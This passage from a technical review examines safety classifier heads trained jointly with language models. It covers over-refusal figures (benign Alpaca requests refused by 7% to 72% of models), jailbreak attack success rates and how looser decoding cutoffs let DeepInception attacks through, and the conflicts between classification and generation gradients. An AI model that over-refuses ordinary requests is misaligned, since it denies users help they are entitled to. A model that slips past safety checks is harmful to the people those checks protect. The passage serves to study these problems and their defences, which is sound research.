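Its general abilities changed much less. Its score on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, fell from 7.56 to 7.38. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, rose from 41.09% to 41.77%. Accuracy on the general knowledge test MMLU fell from 59.1% to 58.2%. Across ten tests that Li and Kim ran without the [CLS] token, no score moved by more than 2.4 points for Mistral-7B or 1.4 points for Llama-2-7B. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.48 to 5.58 for Llama-2-7B and fell from 5.97 to 5.72 for Mistral-7B.

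One would expect changes of this size, in both directions, from almost any light fine-tuning. They put a rough limit on how much the whole procedure lowered the model's scores on these tests. However, the Mistral-7B comparison is with the original chat model, not with a version fine-tuned on the same data without a classifier, so it doesn't show how much of the change is due to the head.

### How much comes from acting on the verdict

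Li and Kim came close to isolating the backbone's effect in Llama-2-7B by removing [CLS] from the jointly trained model's input. Without [CLS], the reply cannot draw on a verdict, an inserted refusal or an extra hidden state, so joint training can affect it only through the altered weights. They compared this model's attack success rates with those of a model fine-tuned on the same data without a classifier. On direct AdvBench requests, both models had a rate of 1.15%, or about 6 failures in 520. On HEx-PHI, the rates were 3.03% and 3.33%, or about 10 and 11 failures in 330.

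In this test, the classifier's gradient made no measurable difference to the model's own refusals. However, a model that already refuses almost 99% of direct requests has very little room to improve. A more informative test would remove [CLS] and use the jailbreaks that worked well against the model without a classifier, with success rates as high as 93%.

Other results suggest that these refusals depend heavily on the decoding rules. Li and Kim kept the weights fixed and varied the cutoff at which the classifier's probability counts as a malicious verdict. On DeepInception, the attack success rate was 6% at the default cutoff and 66% at the loosest one. The verdict switched to malicious an average of about 13 tokens into the reply at the default cutoff and 221 tokens at the loosest, by which time the model has probably written most of the harmful content. Raising the number of consecutive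 malicious verdicts required from one to five also increased the attack success rate from 2% to 14%. If the backbone were producing most of these refusals by itself, these settings should have little effect.

[CLS] can also affect the reply through attention, without any inserted words. To test this, Li and Kim turned off the inserted refusals and added a harmful instruction partway through a harmless reply. Allowing the reply to attend to [CLS] affected how the model continued, and increasing the weight on that attention strengthened the effect. Their one example is staged, so it shows that this route exists but not how much it contributes to the main results.

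Li and Kim found that removing either the special attention rules or the inserted refusals made attacks more successful. This ablation is hard to interpret because they removed the attention rules by letting [CLS] draw on the whole request and the whole reply, rather than by cutting the reply off from [CLS]. That mostly tests which text the classifier should use for its verdict.

Most of the gain probably comes from acting on the classifier's verdict, so the large drops in attack success rate are poor evidence that the backbone's features changed. The model seems to return to ordinary fine-tuned behavior when the token is absent, which is useful for a developer who wants to add a classifier without disturbing the generator.

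### A head that disappears after training

Chen and colleagues developed PreSafe, which produces no safety verdict to act on, after noticing that reasoning models refuse far more often when their written reasoning is turned off. With reasoning on, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B failed to refuse 70.9% of the requests in StrongReject, a set of 313 requests that violate usage policies. With reasoning off, it failed to refuse 3.1%. The model can evidently recognize most of these requests before it starts to reason. However, turning reasoning off also cuts its score on AIME 2024, a competition math test, from 50.0% to 19.3%.

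Chen and colleagues used the 7B model with its reasoning off, together with DeepSeek-V3, to record which requests a safer model refused. A small BERT classifier learned to predict those decisions and gave each training request a refusal probability p′. They then trained the reasoning model for two epochs, using rank-16 LoRA adapters, on about 5,000 harmful and 3,000 benign requests generated with GPT-5. The generation loss trained it to refuse harmful requests at once and to reason normally about benign ones. The head's loss, which compares the head's output with p′, had a weight of λ = 0.5.

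Replacing the hard label y with a target probability makes the gradient on the hidden states proportional to p − p′, the difference between the head's prediction and its target. The gradient reaches zero when the two match, which puts some limit on how far the hidden states have to move.

PreSafe's classifier head averages the last-layer hidden states over the request, so most of its direct effect is on positions where the next token is still part of the request. Later tokens use only the states that enter each layer, so the last-layer states at these positions are not used to generate the reply. The head must therefore affect the reply mainly through the shared weights and the lower-layer states that later tokens can use.

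The effect is large all the same, at least on one of the two tests. Chen and colleagues retrained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with λ = 0 and the same settings. They scored it on StrongReject and on 250 requests from WildJailbreak, which consists of adversarially worded prompts:

| Attack success rate | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.0% | 64.4% |
| Fine-tuned, λ = 0 | 11.2% | 53.6% |
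| Fine-tuned, λ = 0.5 | 5.4% | 18.8% |

On StrongReject, ordinary fine-tuning produced 54.8 of the 60.6 points of improvement, and the head produced the other 5.8, or about 18 replies. The model that judged refusals was 92.8% accurate when measured against the votes of four judge models, so a difference of 18 replies is weak evidence that the head helped. On WildJailbreak, the head produced 34.8 points of improvement and fine-tuning 10.8. The head's share is about 87 of 250 replies, far too many to attribute to judging errors. Training on refusals seems to have taught the model to refuse plainly worded requests, while the head helped it extend this to adversarial ones.

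PreSafe's results are the best available evidence that a safety head's gradient can change what a backbone does without the head. Another possible explanation is that the gain comes from the information in the teacher's refusals, and that a head is only one way to train the model on it. Chen and colleagues tried using the language-model head instead, training the model to match the next-token probabilities it produces with reasoning off, but this helped only a little. The comparison is imperfect because the standard version of PreSafe also used refusals from DeepSeek-V3. However, a version that learned only from the model's own refusals did almost as well, with attack success rates of 3.4% on StrongReject and 24.4% on WildJailbreak, as scored by a different judge.

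The other explanation is that the head made the model more likely to refuse any request, harmful or not. Attack success rate can't rule this out, since a model that refuses every request scores zero.

### Over-refusal and reasoning after PreSafe

To check for over-refusal, Chen and colleagues gave six models 500 benign requests from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, along with the harmful requests from StrongReject:

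| Model | Benign refused, before | Benign refused, after | Harmful refused, before | Harmful refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 4.0% | 11.4% | 34.0% | 94.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.4% | 7.0% | 47.1% | 92.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7.8% | 8.8% | 49.4% | 95.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.8% | 10.4% | 74.0% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.8% | 10.8% | 73.6% | 95.5% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 9.0% | 13.8% | 33.0% | 93.0% |

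With PreSafe, refusals of benign requests rose in four models and fell in the two that had started with the highest rates. Afterwards, all six models refused between 7.0% and 13.8% of benign requests. R2D, a rival method with no classifier head, reached 37% to 72% on the same models. So PreSafe doesn't simply make models refuse everything, and it increased refusals of harmful requests much more than it increased refusals of benign ones in any model.

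In the 7B model, which was used for the λ = 0 comparison, benign refusals almost tripled, from about 20 requests in 500 to 57. Over-refusal was not reported for the λ = 0 version, so the head may have caused all of that increase or none of it. Alpaca is also a lenient test because most of its requests don't sound dangerous. A model could pass it and still refuse to explain how to kill a Python process. It is also hard to believe that Qwen3-4B refused one everyday instruction in six before training, and the judge may have wrongly counted some of its responses as refusals.

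Reasoning scores went both ways:

| Test | 7B, before | 7B, after | 8B, before | 8B, after | 14B, before | 14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 50.0% | 46.0% | 40.0% | 47.3% | 56.7% | 49.3% |
| MATH-500 (math problems) | 89.8% | 90.7% | 87.4% | 87.6% | 91.8% | 91.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 42.2% | 46.3% | 42.3% | 44.1% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| HumanEval Plus (coding) | 39.6% | 60.3% | 45.7% | 45.7% | 72.0% | 76.2% |

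AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 14B model's drop of 7.4 points amounts to about two problems. The larger tests show no sign of harm. The 7B model gained 20 points in coding, but PreSafe's classifier head is probably not the cause, because SafeChain, a fine-tuning method without the head, raised the same model's coding score to 61.6%.

The map of weight changes has the same weakness because it also compares the models before and after training. The attention matrices and the matrices that write back to the hidden state changed comparatively little, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the head changes specific pathways and doesn't affect reasoning. But ordinary fine-tuning also shaped that pattern, and its effect on StrongReject was nine times the head's. Chen and colleagues trained a λ = 0 version of one of the two models in the map, and subtracting its weights would have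 been a more direct way to look for the head's contribution.

### Other safety losses on the hidden states

*SafeKey* (2025) also fine-tunes reasoning models with a safety classifier head, and it gives some independent support for PreSafe's result. It adds a second training objective, query-mask modeling. The head and the objective each improved safety on its own, and the two together worked best.

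SafeKey's results also depended on which hidden states its classifiers used. One classifier uses the opening of the model's reasoning, before the sentence in which the model commits to an answer or a refusal. The other averages over the request and that opening. Using both gave better safety than using only the first. Of the variants tested, averaging over all the tokens in the classifier's input gave the worst mean result across three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models. PreSafe's head uses only the request, so both methods take the useful signal from early tokens, but from different spans.

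The generation loss can also influence the classifier. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) tests this with a guard model, a model that screens requests and outputs for another system, built on the three-billion-weight Qwen2.5-Omni. The guard has safety heads and also learns to write a rationale and a verdict. Only the heads were active in the tests, so the writing task could help only by changing the shared weights. Adding it raised the heads' recall, the share of unsafe items caught, from 76.2% to 82.2% on the paper's own benchmark. F1 rose from 88.6% to 89.0% on requests but fell from 73.4% to 72.6% on responses. The shared features can therefore benefit from both losses, though not on every task. These scores measure only classification, so they don't show how the heads affected the generated text.

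Two other methods leave out the learned head but push the hidden states along a safety direction in much the same way. *HARC* (2026) uses one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. For a harmful prompt, its loss is

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where p_harm and p_ref are the cosines between the hidden state and each direction, and m is a margin. This differs from a classifier's push in two respects. The loss is zero once both cosines exceed m, so the push stops completely. And the gradient of a cosine with respect to h is always at right angles to h, so to first order it turns the hidden state without making it longer. HARC also trains on refusal text and adds a KL penalty, which gets the largest weight of the four terms because general ability is the property most easily lost in fine-tuning.

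*Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) uses a loss that moves the cosine between a prompt's representation and a refusal direction toward 1 for harmful prompts and toward −1 for harmless ones. Training updates the refusal direction at fixed intervals. If the cosine reached 1 for every harmful prompt, their representations would all point in the same direction at the layer where the loss is applied, whether the prompts concerned fraud or weapons. Such an extreme loss of variety matters less here than it would in a chat model, because the trained model serves only as a teacher that filters data and supplies refusal labels while another model is learning.

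### Comparisons that isolate the head

The λ = 0 run is the most important comparison. It should start from the same weights as the joint run and train on the same text, in the same order, for the same number of steps. If the classifier normally affects generation, the developer should switch it off in the joint model before comparing their outputs. For DIRECTOR this means setting γ to 0, and for Li and Kim's model it means removing [CLS].

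In DIRECTOR, the batches of labeled text have no effect at λ = 0, so the two runs should have the same number of ordinary batches. The optimizer can also complicate the comparison. PreSafe uses AdamW, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. Adding a second loss therefore leaves the total step roughly the same size, and the generation loss contributes a smaller share of it. Some of the difference between the two runs may then come from weaker training on the text rather than from what the backbone learned from the classifier.

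Two runs with identical settings but different random seeds also produce different weights and hidden states. Comparing two λ = 0 runs with different seeds shows how large this difference is. If the joint model's hidden states differ from those of the first λ = 0 run by no more than the second run's do, the comparison shows no effect of joint training.

To test whether joint training made harmfulness easier to detect, the developer freezes the λ = 0 model and the joint model, trains a new linear classifier (a probe) on each, and compares their accuracy on requests from a different source. The accuracy of the joint model's own head isn't enough evidence, because hidden states can carry a clear safety signal without joint training. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) describes three code-writing models that complied with most harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Linear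 probes on the last prompt token still separated 300 harmful from 300 benign requests, with an AUC above 0.97 in the late layers. A jointly trained head could therefore reach 97% accuracy even if joint training did nothing to make harmfulness easier to detect.

Those probes were trained separately for each model, so their accuracy doesn't show whether the old safety direction is still in place. Applying the λ = 0 model's probe to the joint model without refitting would test this. If the old probe's accuracy dropped sharply but a new probe's did not, that would mean the joint model still encodes the information, but along a different direction.

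The last comparison trains the head on shuffled labels. The developer keeps the same requests and the same proportion of "unsafe" labels, but assigns the labels at random. This head still sends a gradient into the backbone, but one unrelated to harm. If the hidden states change as much as they do with true labels, adding a second loss caused the change, not the safety concept. Similarly, if the attack success rate also falls with shuffled labels, the training has probably just disturbed the model or made it refuse more in general.

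Shuffled labels don't automatically produce a gradient of the same size at the hidden states as true labels do. With true labels, the head's error soon falls toward zero, and the gradient shrinks with it. With random labels that are half "unsafe", the error stays near 0.5 and keeps the gradient large, unless the model memorizes the labels. But the updates to w mostly cancel when the labels are random, so w stays short, which reduces the gradient. The developer can measure the gradient in both runs and adjust λ until the sizes roughly match. Training should also be short, because a model with billions of weights can memorize 8,000 random labels if it is trained on them often enough, and memorizing them would itself change the features. Neither Arora and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report a run with shuffled labels. PreSafe would be the easier of the two to test this way, because it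 already has a λ = 0 version and has no head to switch off.

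## Conflicts between the classification and generation gradients

Let g_gen be the gradient of the generation loss on the backbone's weights and g_cls the gradient of the classification loss, before multiplying by λ. The cosine of the angle between them is

cos = g_gen·g_cls / (‖g_gen‖·‖g_cls‖)

The classification and generation gradients conflict when the cosine of the angle between them is negative. A small step that follows only the classifier's gradient then raises the generation loss. But joint training follows the sum of both gradients, so the model can still get better at predicting text while they conflict.

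### How much conflict it takes to do harm

One step of joint training changes the weights by −η(g_gen + λg_cls). To first order, the generation loss changes by the product of its gradient and this step:

ΔL_gen ≈ −η(‖g_gen‖² + λ g_gen·g_cls)

The first term is the progress the model would make without the classifier. The second is the classifier's contribution, which slows this progress if the cosine is negative. The generation loss rises only if the second term outweighs the first, which requires a negative cosine and

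λ > ‖g_gen‖ / (‖g_cls‖·|cos|)

Suppose the cosine between the two gradients is −0.5 and the classifier's gradient has norm 1. If the generation gradient also has norm 1, the generation loss rises only when λ exceeds 2. If it has norm 0.02, that threshold is 0.04. With λ at 0.1, the generation loss in the first case falls by 0.95η instead of η, so the classifier slows learning by 5%. In the second case, the loss rises by 0.0006η, whereas it would have fallen by 0.0004η without the classifier.

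A small generation gradient usually means the model already fits its training text well, so a well-fitted model is easier to disturb. One example is a chat model fine-tuned on replies much like its own. The threshold also tends to be low early in training if the head is new, because the classification gradient g_cls is large at that stage.

The norm in this formula is that of the average gradient over the training text. Noise in the gradient from a single small batch increases its norm, so a threshold computed from one batch is usually too high. The formula also leaves out curvature. At a minimum of the generation loss, g_gen and the first-order change are both zero, but almost any movement raises the loss slightly. Finally, the formula assumes plain gradient descent, not an optimizer such as AdamW.

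The two gradients normally conflict strongly late in training. If joint training converges, the total gradient is zero, so g_gen = −λg_cls. Unless both gradients are zero, their cosine is then −1 and the threshold equals λ. A negative cosine at that point means only that the two losses have different minima.

### Which examples cause conflict

The gradients at the last hidden state h give a rough idea of when the two losses conflict. An unsafe label pushes h along the classifier's weight vector w. This lowers the generation loss if it raises the score of the actual next token by more than the probability-weighted average over all tokens. For example, if moving h along w makes "Sorry" more likely, the two losses push h in compatible directions when the training text refuses the unsafe request, but conflict when it answers. Updates to shared weights complicate this picture, but it suggests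 that the cosine between the gradients depends heavily on the replies in the training data.

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the gradients of two losses on text conflicted more as the share of harmful examples in a user's data rose. One loss trained a chat model on that data. The other kept the model's next-token probabilities on harmful prompts close to those of the original, safer model. The cosine between the two gradients was 0.02 with no harmful examples, −0.05 when a quarter of the examples were harmful, −0.09 when half were, and −0.16 when all were.

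A safety head should therefore conflict less with generation when the model trains on refusals and ordinary replies than when the training text contains harmful answers. DIRECTOR, which uses Reddit conversations and a toxicity classifier, may be closer to the second case.

### Gradient surgery

PCGrad, which Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, removes the conflicting part of each gradient before the update. With two losses, and a = λg_cls, each step works as follows:

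1. Compute g_gen and a separately.
2. If g_gen·a is zero or positive, add the two gradients as usual.
3. If it is negative, subtract from each gradient its component along the other:
   g_gen′ = g_gen − (g_gen·a / ‖a‖²)a
   a′ = a − (a·g_gen / ‖g_gen‖²)g_gen
4. Update the weights with g_gen′ + a′.

With more than two losses, PCGrad goes through the others in random order for each gradient.

In the example where the generation gradient has norm 0.02 and the classifier's weighted gradient has norm 0.1, the plain sum raises the generation loss by 0.0006η. After surgery, the classifier's gradient a′ is at right angles to g_gen, so it no longer affects the generation loss to first order. Surgery also removes a quarter of the generation gradient's effect on the generation loss, which therefore falls by 0.0003η.

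Collecting terms in step 4 shows that, with two losses, PCGrad is a weighted sum whose weights change at every step. When the gradients conflict, the update equals

(1 + |cos|·‖a‖/‖g_gen‖)·g_gen + (1 + |cos|·‖g_gen‖/‖a‖)·a

PCGrad scales up the smaller gradient more than the larger one. In the example, it multiplies the generation gradient by 3.5 and the classifier's by 1.1, which gives the same direction as lowering λ from 0.1 to about 0.03, below the threshold of 0.04. If the two gradients have equal norms, the multipliers are equal, and PCGrad takes a longer step in the same direction as the plain sum.

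Newer methods often project only one gradient. SafeGrad projects the user's gradient and leaves the safety gradient unchanged. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) chooses at random which gradient to project, so that the projection doesn't always favor the same loss. To protect generation, a developer would project only the classifier's gradient. In the example, the generation loss would then fall by the full 0.0004η.

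A single batch gives only a noisy estimate of the direction to protect. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead compute gradients on small datasets chosen to represent general abilities, such as helpfulness and truthfulness. They then remove the part of the safety gradient that lies in the span of these gradients, whether or not it conflicts with them. The directions also go out of date as the weights change. In one set of runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy on the factual test SimpleQA was 3.33% before safety training. After training, it was 3.35% when they recomputed the directions every five steps and 1.50% when they never recomputed them.

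### Gating the classifier's loss

Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, treat one loss as the main loss and the other as useful only if it helps the main one. Their simplest rule adds the auxiliary gradient to the shared weights' update when its cosine similarity with the main gradient is at least zero, and drops it otherwise. A second version multiplies the auxiliary gradient by the cosine similarity, or by zero if the similarity is negative. They prove that, under standard conditions, training converges to a point where the main loss has zero gradient, which a fixed λ doesn't guarantee.

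If the cosine between the two gradients were −0.5, either rule would update the backbone in that step using only the generation loss. The classifier head could still learn, because its weights aren't shared. This is like applying a stop-gradient between the head and the backbone only when the losses conflict.

Gating works poorly if the true cosine between the two gradients is close to zero. Noise then makes the measured cosine negative in about half the batches, so the simple rule drops about half the classifier's updates more or less at random. The second version also multiplies the remaining updates by tiny numbers, which almost removes the classifier's effect on the backbone and would defeat the purpose of PreSafe's head.

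*GTA* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar rule for models that write a guess, reason about it and then give a final label. Supervised learning trains the guess, and reinforcement learning trains the final label. When the two gradients conflict, the update uses only the reinforcement-learning loss. On tweets labeled by emotion, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 92.5% accuracy, compared with 91.4% for supervised training alone and 82.5% for reinforcement learning alone. The method also adds the guess and applies the two losses to separate tokens, so these scores don't show how much the rule for conflicting gradients helped.

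### Whether a tuned weighted sum does as well

Changing gradients at every step may be unnecessary if a good choice of λ gives the same result. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma et al., 2022) found that simply adding the losses matched specialized multi-task optimizers when combined with standard regularization and stabilization techniques. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani et al., 2022) tried many fixed weights on translation and vision tasks and found that specialized optimizers gave no better trade-offs. It attributes many earlier gains to poorly tuned baselines. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports similar evidence, although its gradients come from different wordings of the same task and have fairly high positive cosine similarities.

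This result is less surprising given that, with two losses, PCGrad only changes their relative weight. It can still help if the best weight changes a lot during training. For a safety head, it might lower the classifier's weight as the model learns to fit its text, which a fixed λ can't do.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* that weighted sums fail when preferences conflict, such as those for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their method, RACO, starts from the weighted gradient and searches nearby for a direction that further improves whichever objective would improve least. It also limits the correction so that an objective with a small weight doesn't dominate the update. They report better trade-offs than other methods on summarization and safety tasks with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. However, they prove that RACO approaches points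 where the same weighted loss has zero gradient. Plain gradient descent on that loss does too, so any advantage must come from which point RACO reaches or how fast it gets there.

Sun and colleagues offer some evidence that projection works better than adding data. Safety fine-tuning lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 67.3% to 57.1%. With projection, it fell only to 60.3%, and the model scored 94.8% on StrongReject, a safety test, compared with 97.3% after ordinary safety fine-tuning. Adding an equal amount of general data instead gave 58.6% on IFEval and 71.4% on StrongReject. The difference on StrongReject is large, but only one data mixture was tested, and another might have done better.

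It makes sense for a developer with one safety head to try several values of λ before gradient surgery. The search can include the λ = 0 run.

### How often gradients conflict in language models

Gradient conflict seems to be rare in pretraining. In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model on text in six languages and a 750-million-parameter model on English text from six domains, treating each language or domain as a separate task. Cosine similarities between gradients from different languages seldom fell below −0.1, and those between English domains were mostly positive. PCGrad performed about as well as ordinary mixed training, as expected if gradients rarely conflict. Li and colleagues note that conflict is common in vision models and smaller language models.

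Studies of safety training report more conflict. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on a sentiment task while training it to refuse harmful requests, and the two gradients had a negative inner product in a large fraction of steps. SafeGrad's mean cosine of 0.02 on harmless user data is compatible with this result, because a mean near zero can include many negative batches. The safety losses also differ, since NeuronGuard trains the model to refuse even with its most safety-relevant neurons switched off, while SafeGrad only tries to preserve the original model's behavior.

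Model size probably doesn't explain the difference from *PiKE*. The models in the safety studies are mostly larger, at four to eight billion weights, and by Li and colleagues' account, larger models should have less conflict. The data matter more. In pretraining, every task is next-token prediction on ordinary text, so much of each gradient reflects shared grammar and vocabulary. Safety training teaches refusals that other training text may contradict. When Yi and colleagues changed only the share of harmful data, the cosine between the gradients went from slightly positive to negative.

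The stage of training may also affect how much the gradients conflict. Li and colleagues found that gradients became less similar as pretraining went on, and safety training starts after pretraining ends. No study measured the same pair of losses at both stages, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The two sets of results are also closer than they sound. SafeGrad's −0.05 with a quarter of the data harmful is within the range that Li and colleagues describe as little conflict. The threshold formula shows when cosines of this size could raise the generation loss:

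| Cosine | Threshold for λ, equal norms | Threshold for λ, generation gradient 50 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2 | 0.04 |
| −0.16 | 6.25 | 0.125 |
| −0.05 | 20 | 0.4 |

DIRECTOR used a weight of 0.2 and PreSafe used 0.5. If the two gradients had equal norms, neither weight would come close to the threshold at any of these cosines. If the generation gradient were 50 times smaller than the classification gradient, PreSafe's weight would exceed all three thresholds. The ratio of norms therefore matters at least as much as the cosine, but studies report it less often.

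Rao and Rachuri (2026), in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, compared the gradients of the two tasks in Janus-Pro, a model that answers questions about images and also generates them. They used preference training, which makes a preferred output more likely relative to a rejected one. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the mean cosine between the two gradients was −0.0001, but the generation gradient was about 14 times larger, mainly because an image has 576 tokens and an answer has 30 to 100. Training on questions alone raised the answer score by 0.26 on a six-point scale. Training on both tasks with equal weights removed this gain, and PCGrad didn't restore it. Balancing the gradient sizes gave gains of 0.01 to 0.04, which were too small to be statistically significant.

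Here the larger gradient dominated the smaller one without opposing it. The same can happen to a safety head's gradient if the developer sums the generation loss over all the tokens in a reply while the classifier contributes only one loss term per request. Averaging the generation loss over tokens avoids this.

A near-zero cosine can be hard to interpret because noise moves measured cosines toward zero. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports cosines of about 0.006 over all of a model's weights, even where its tests found significant correlations. Rao and Rachuri checked for this effect by comparing batches from the same task, which had mean cosines of only 0.040 for questions and 0.006 for images. Dividing the cosine between tasks by the geometric mean of these two values roughly corrects for noise and gives about −0.006, so the gradients in Janus-Pro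 do seem close to orthogonal.

Results can differ for other models that combine the same two tasks. *Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) found an average cosine of −0.13 between the gradients for image understanding and image generation, with mostly negative values after the first phase of training. None of these studies measured the gradient of a linear safety head, so the cosine for a model such as PreSafe could be larger or smaller than any they reported.

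### Whether conflict predicts damage

The most direct test uses two small artificial tasks. In *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer both to draw colored grids from descriptions and to answer questions about grids with a single token. The two tasks shared every weight, including the output layer. They trained the model 63 times, using seven ways of combining the gradients, and scored each run by its average accuracy on the two tasks.

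Conflict early in training was only weakly correlated with the final score (rank correlation −0.20, confidence interval −0.46 to 0.08). In a separate experiment, the score stayed flat as more of the conflict was projected out and everything else was kept fixed. PCGrad, which removes conflict from each update, averaged 0.820, compared with 0.814 for simply summing the gradients. Yet conflict appeared in a larger share of the network's parts in the PCGrad runs, 64% compared with 42%.

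This is good evidence against using the cosine alone as a warning sign, though the model was trained from scratch and was small enough to train on a laptop. Almost every method trained the model to draw very well, so the methods differed mostly in how well it answered questions. A pretrained chat model has more generation ability to lose. Jiang and colleagues also found that a measure of variety in the hidden states predicted the final score better than any measure of gradient direction.

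Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, found that conflict can be informative when combined with other information. They studied attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention layer, which are unrelated to output heads. For each one, they multiplied a measure of gradient conflict by a measure of how much general ability depends on it compared with safety. They then did safety training on only the quarter of attention heads with the highest scores or only the quarter with the lowest:

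| Average general ability | Original | High-conflict quarter | Random quarter | Low-conflict quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.1% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.9% | 54.8% | 70.5% | 73.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.5% | 19.3% | 30.9% | 32.5% |

Safety was similar or slightly better with the low-conflict quarter in Llama and Qwen, and about five points worse in Mistral. Gradient conflict alone was a much weaker predictor of the loss of ability than the combined score. This loosely fits the threshold formula, since direction alone doesn't determine the harm.

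Cai and colleagues also tried PCGrad on all the attention heads. In Llama, it raised average general ability after safety training from 36.8% to 59.7% with almost no loss of safety. But PCGrad used gradients from the knowledge test MMLU, which ordinary safety training didn't use, and Mistral's MMLU score rose above that of the original model, from 47.0% to 53.1%. The extra data may therefore account for some of the benefit.

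Conflict isn't necessary for damage. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, studied the reverse problem, in which training on harmless text weakens refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 everyday instructions, and the success rate of attacks on it rose from about 6% to 76%. When they used 100 instructions chosen for low conflict with safety, the rate still rose to 53% or 67%, depending on the selection method. Across three versions of the model and both methods, low-conflict data did less damage than random data in five of six comparisons.

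Some gradient conflict may be useful. *Resolving Token-Space Gradient Conflicts* (Jeong and Yoon, 2025) describes a dispute over whether conflicting gradients hurt multi-task models or act as regularization, which helps a model generalize. In the paper's vision transformers, giving each task its own copy of the most conflicted layers led to overfitting. For a safety head, the generation loss on held-out text is a more reliable check than the cosine similarity between the two gradients.

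### Next-sentence prediction in BERT and RoBERTa

Language models were pretrained with classifier heads well before safety heads were introduced. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained *BERT* simultaneously to fill in missing words and to classify whether one passage followed another in the original text. In half the examples, the second passage came from elsewhere. The classifier took the hidden state of the [CLS] token as input, and the training loss was the equally weighted sum of the two losses.

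Tests suggested that the classifier helped. Without it, accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 88.4% to 84.9% on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and from 84.4% to 83.9% on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence implies another.

Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *RoBERTa*. When they removed the next-sentence prediction classifier and filled each input with continuous text, accuracy on MNLI rose from 84.0% to 84.7%, and the F1 score on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, rose from 78.7% to 79.1%. They left the classifier out of RoBERTa.

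Liu and colleagues suggest that Devlin and colleagues may have removed the next-sentence prediction loss but kept the paired passages. If so, the BERT comparison is closer to a λ = 0 run, while the RoBERTa comparison also changes the training text. The results show that a model can do as well or better without the classifier's gradient when it reads longer continuous passages, but they don't show that the gradient damaged the backbone.

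The next-sentence label was also too easy. BERT predicted it with 97% to 98% accuracy, which left little error to send back into the backbone. *ALBERT* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found that a model trained on this label could tell whether two consecutive passages were in the right order only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. The model had probably learned to compare topics, which it would already learn from filling in missing words. Safety labels on plainly worded harmful requests could be too easy in the same way.

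### Embedding and generation in GritLM

In a more recent case, Muennighoff, Su and colleagues (*Generative Representational Instruction Tuning*, 2024) fine-tuned Mistral-7B both to write replies and to produce embeddings, which are vectors that a search system can compare to find related texts. They trained this model, GritLM, to minimize a weighted sum of next-token loss and a contrastive loss, which pulls the embeddings of matching texts together and pushes others apart. They also compared GritLM with versions trained for only one of the two tasks.

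| Model | Embedding average | Generation average |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on embedding only | 66.8 | 7.6 |
| Trained on generation only | 41.2 | 55.2 |
| GritLM, trained on both | 66.8 | 55.5 |

The joint model matched each single-task model on that model's own task. The model trained only on embeddings lost nearly all its ability to generate, so the contrastive loss can badly damage the backbone. In the joint model, the generation loss prevented this damage.

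GritLM's two tasks share weights but don't have to share hidden states, an advantage that a safety head may lack. GritLM lets tokens attend to later tokens when it produces an embedding but not when it generates text, so the same text has different hidden states in the two modes. In DIRECTOR and PreSafe, the classifier takes as input hidden states computed in the same way as those used for generation.

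*GEM* (2026) combines the same kinds of loss but keeps ordinary attention. It adds a special token after the end of each reply and takes the embedding from that token. Because the token comes after the reply, the embedding loss can affect the reply only through the shared weights. The joint next-token loss is meant to keep the model from losing its ability to generate text.

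## Loss of variety in the hidden states

A safety head can make the hidden states worse even if its gradient never conflicts with the generation gradient. The head's label divides requests into two groups, and the classification loss depends only on which group a request belongs to, not on any other differences between requests. In the small transformer that Jiang and colleagues trained, variety in the hidden states predicted the final score better than gradient direction did.

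### Why a yes-or-no label favors discarding detail

The head's score depends only on how far h lies along w, so the classification loss does nothing to preserve differences at right angles to w. Differences along w within one class raise the loss, because the loss curve is convex. For a given average score, the loss is lowest when every request in the class has the same score. For example, two unsafe requests with scores of 1 and 3 have an average loss of 0.181, compared with 0.127 if both had a score of 2.

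Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can shrink the remaining differences. A weight that only helps distinguish requests about fraud from requests about weapons adds to the penalty without lowering the classification loss.

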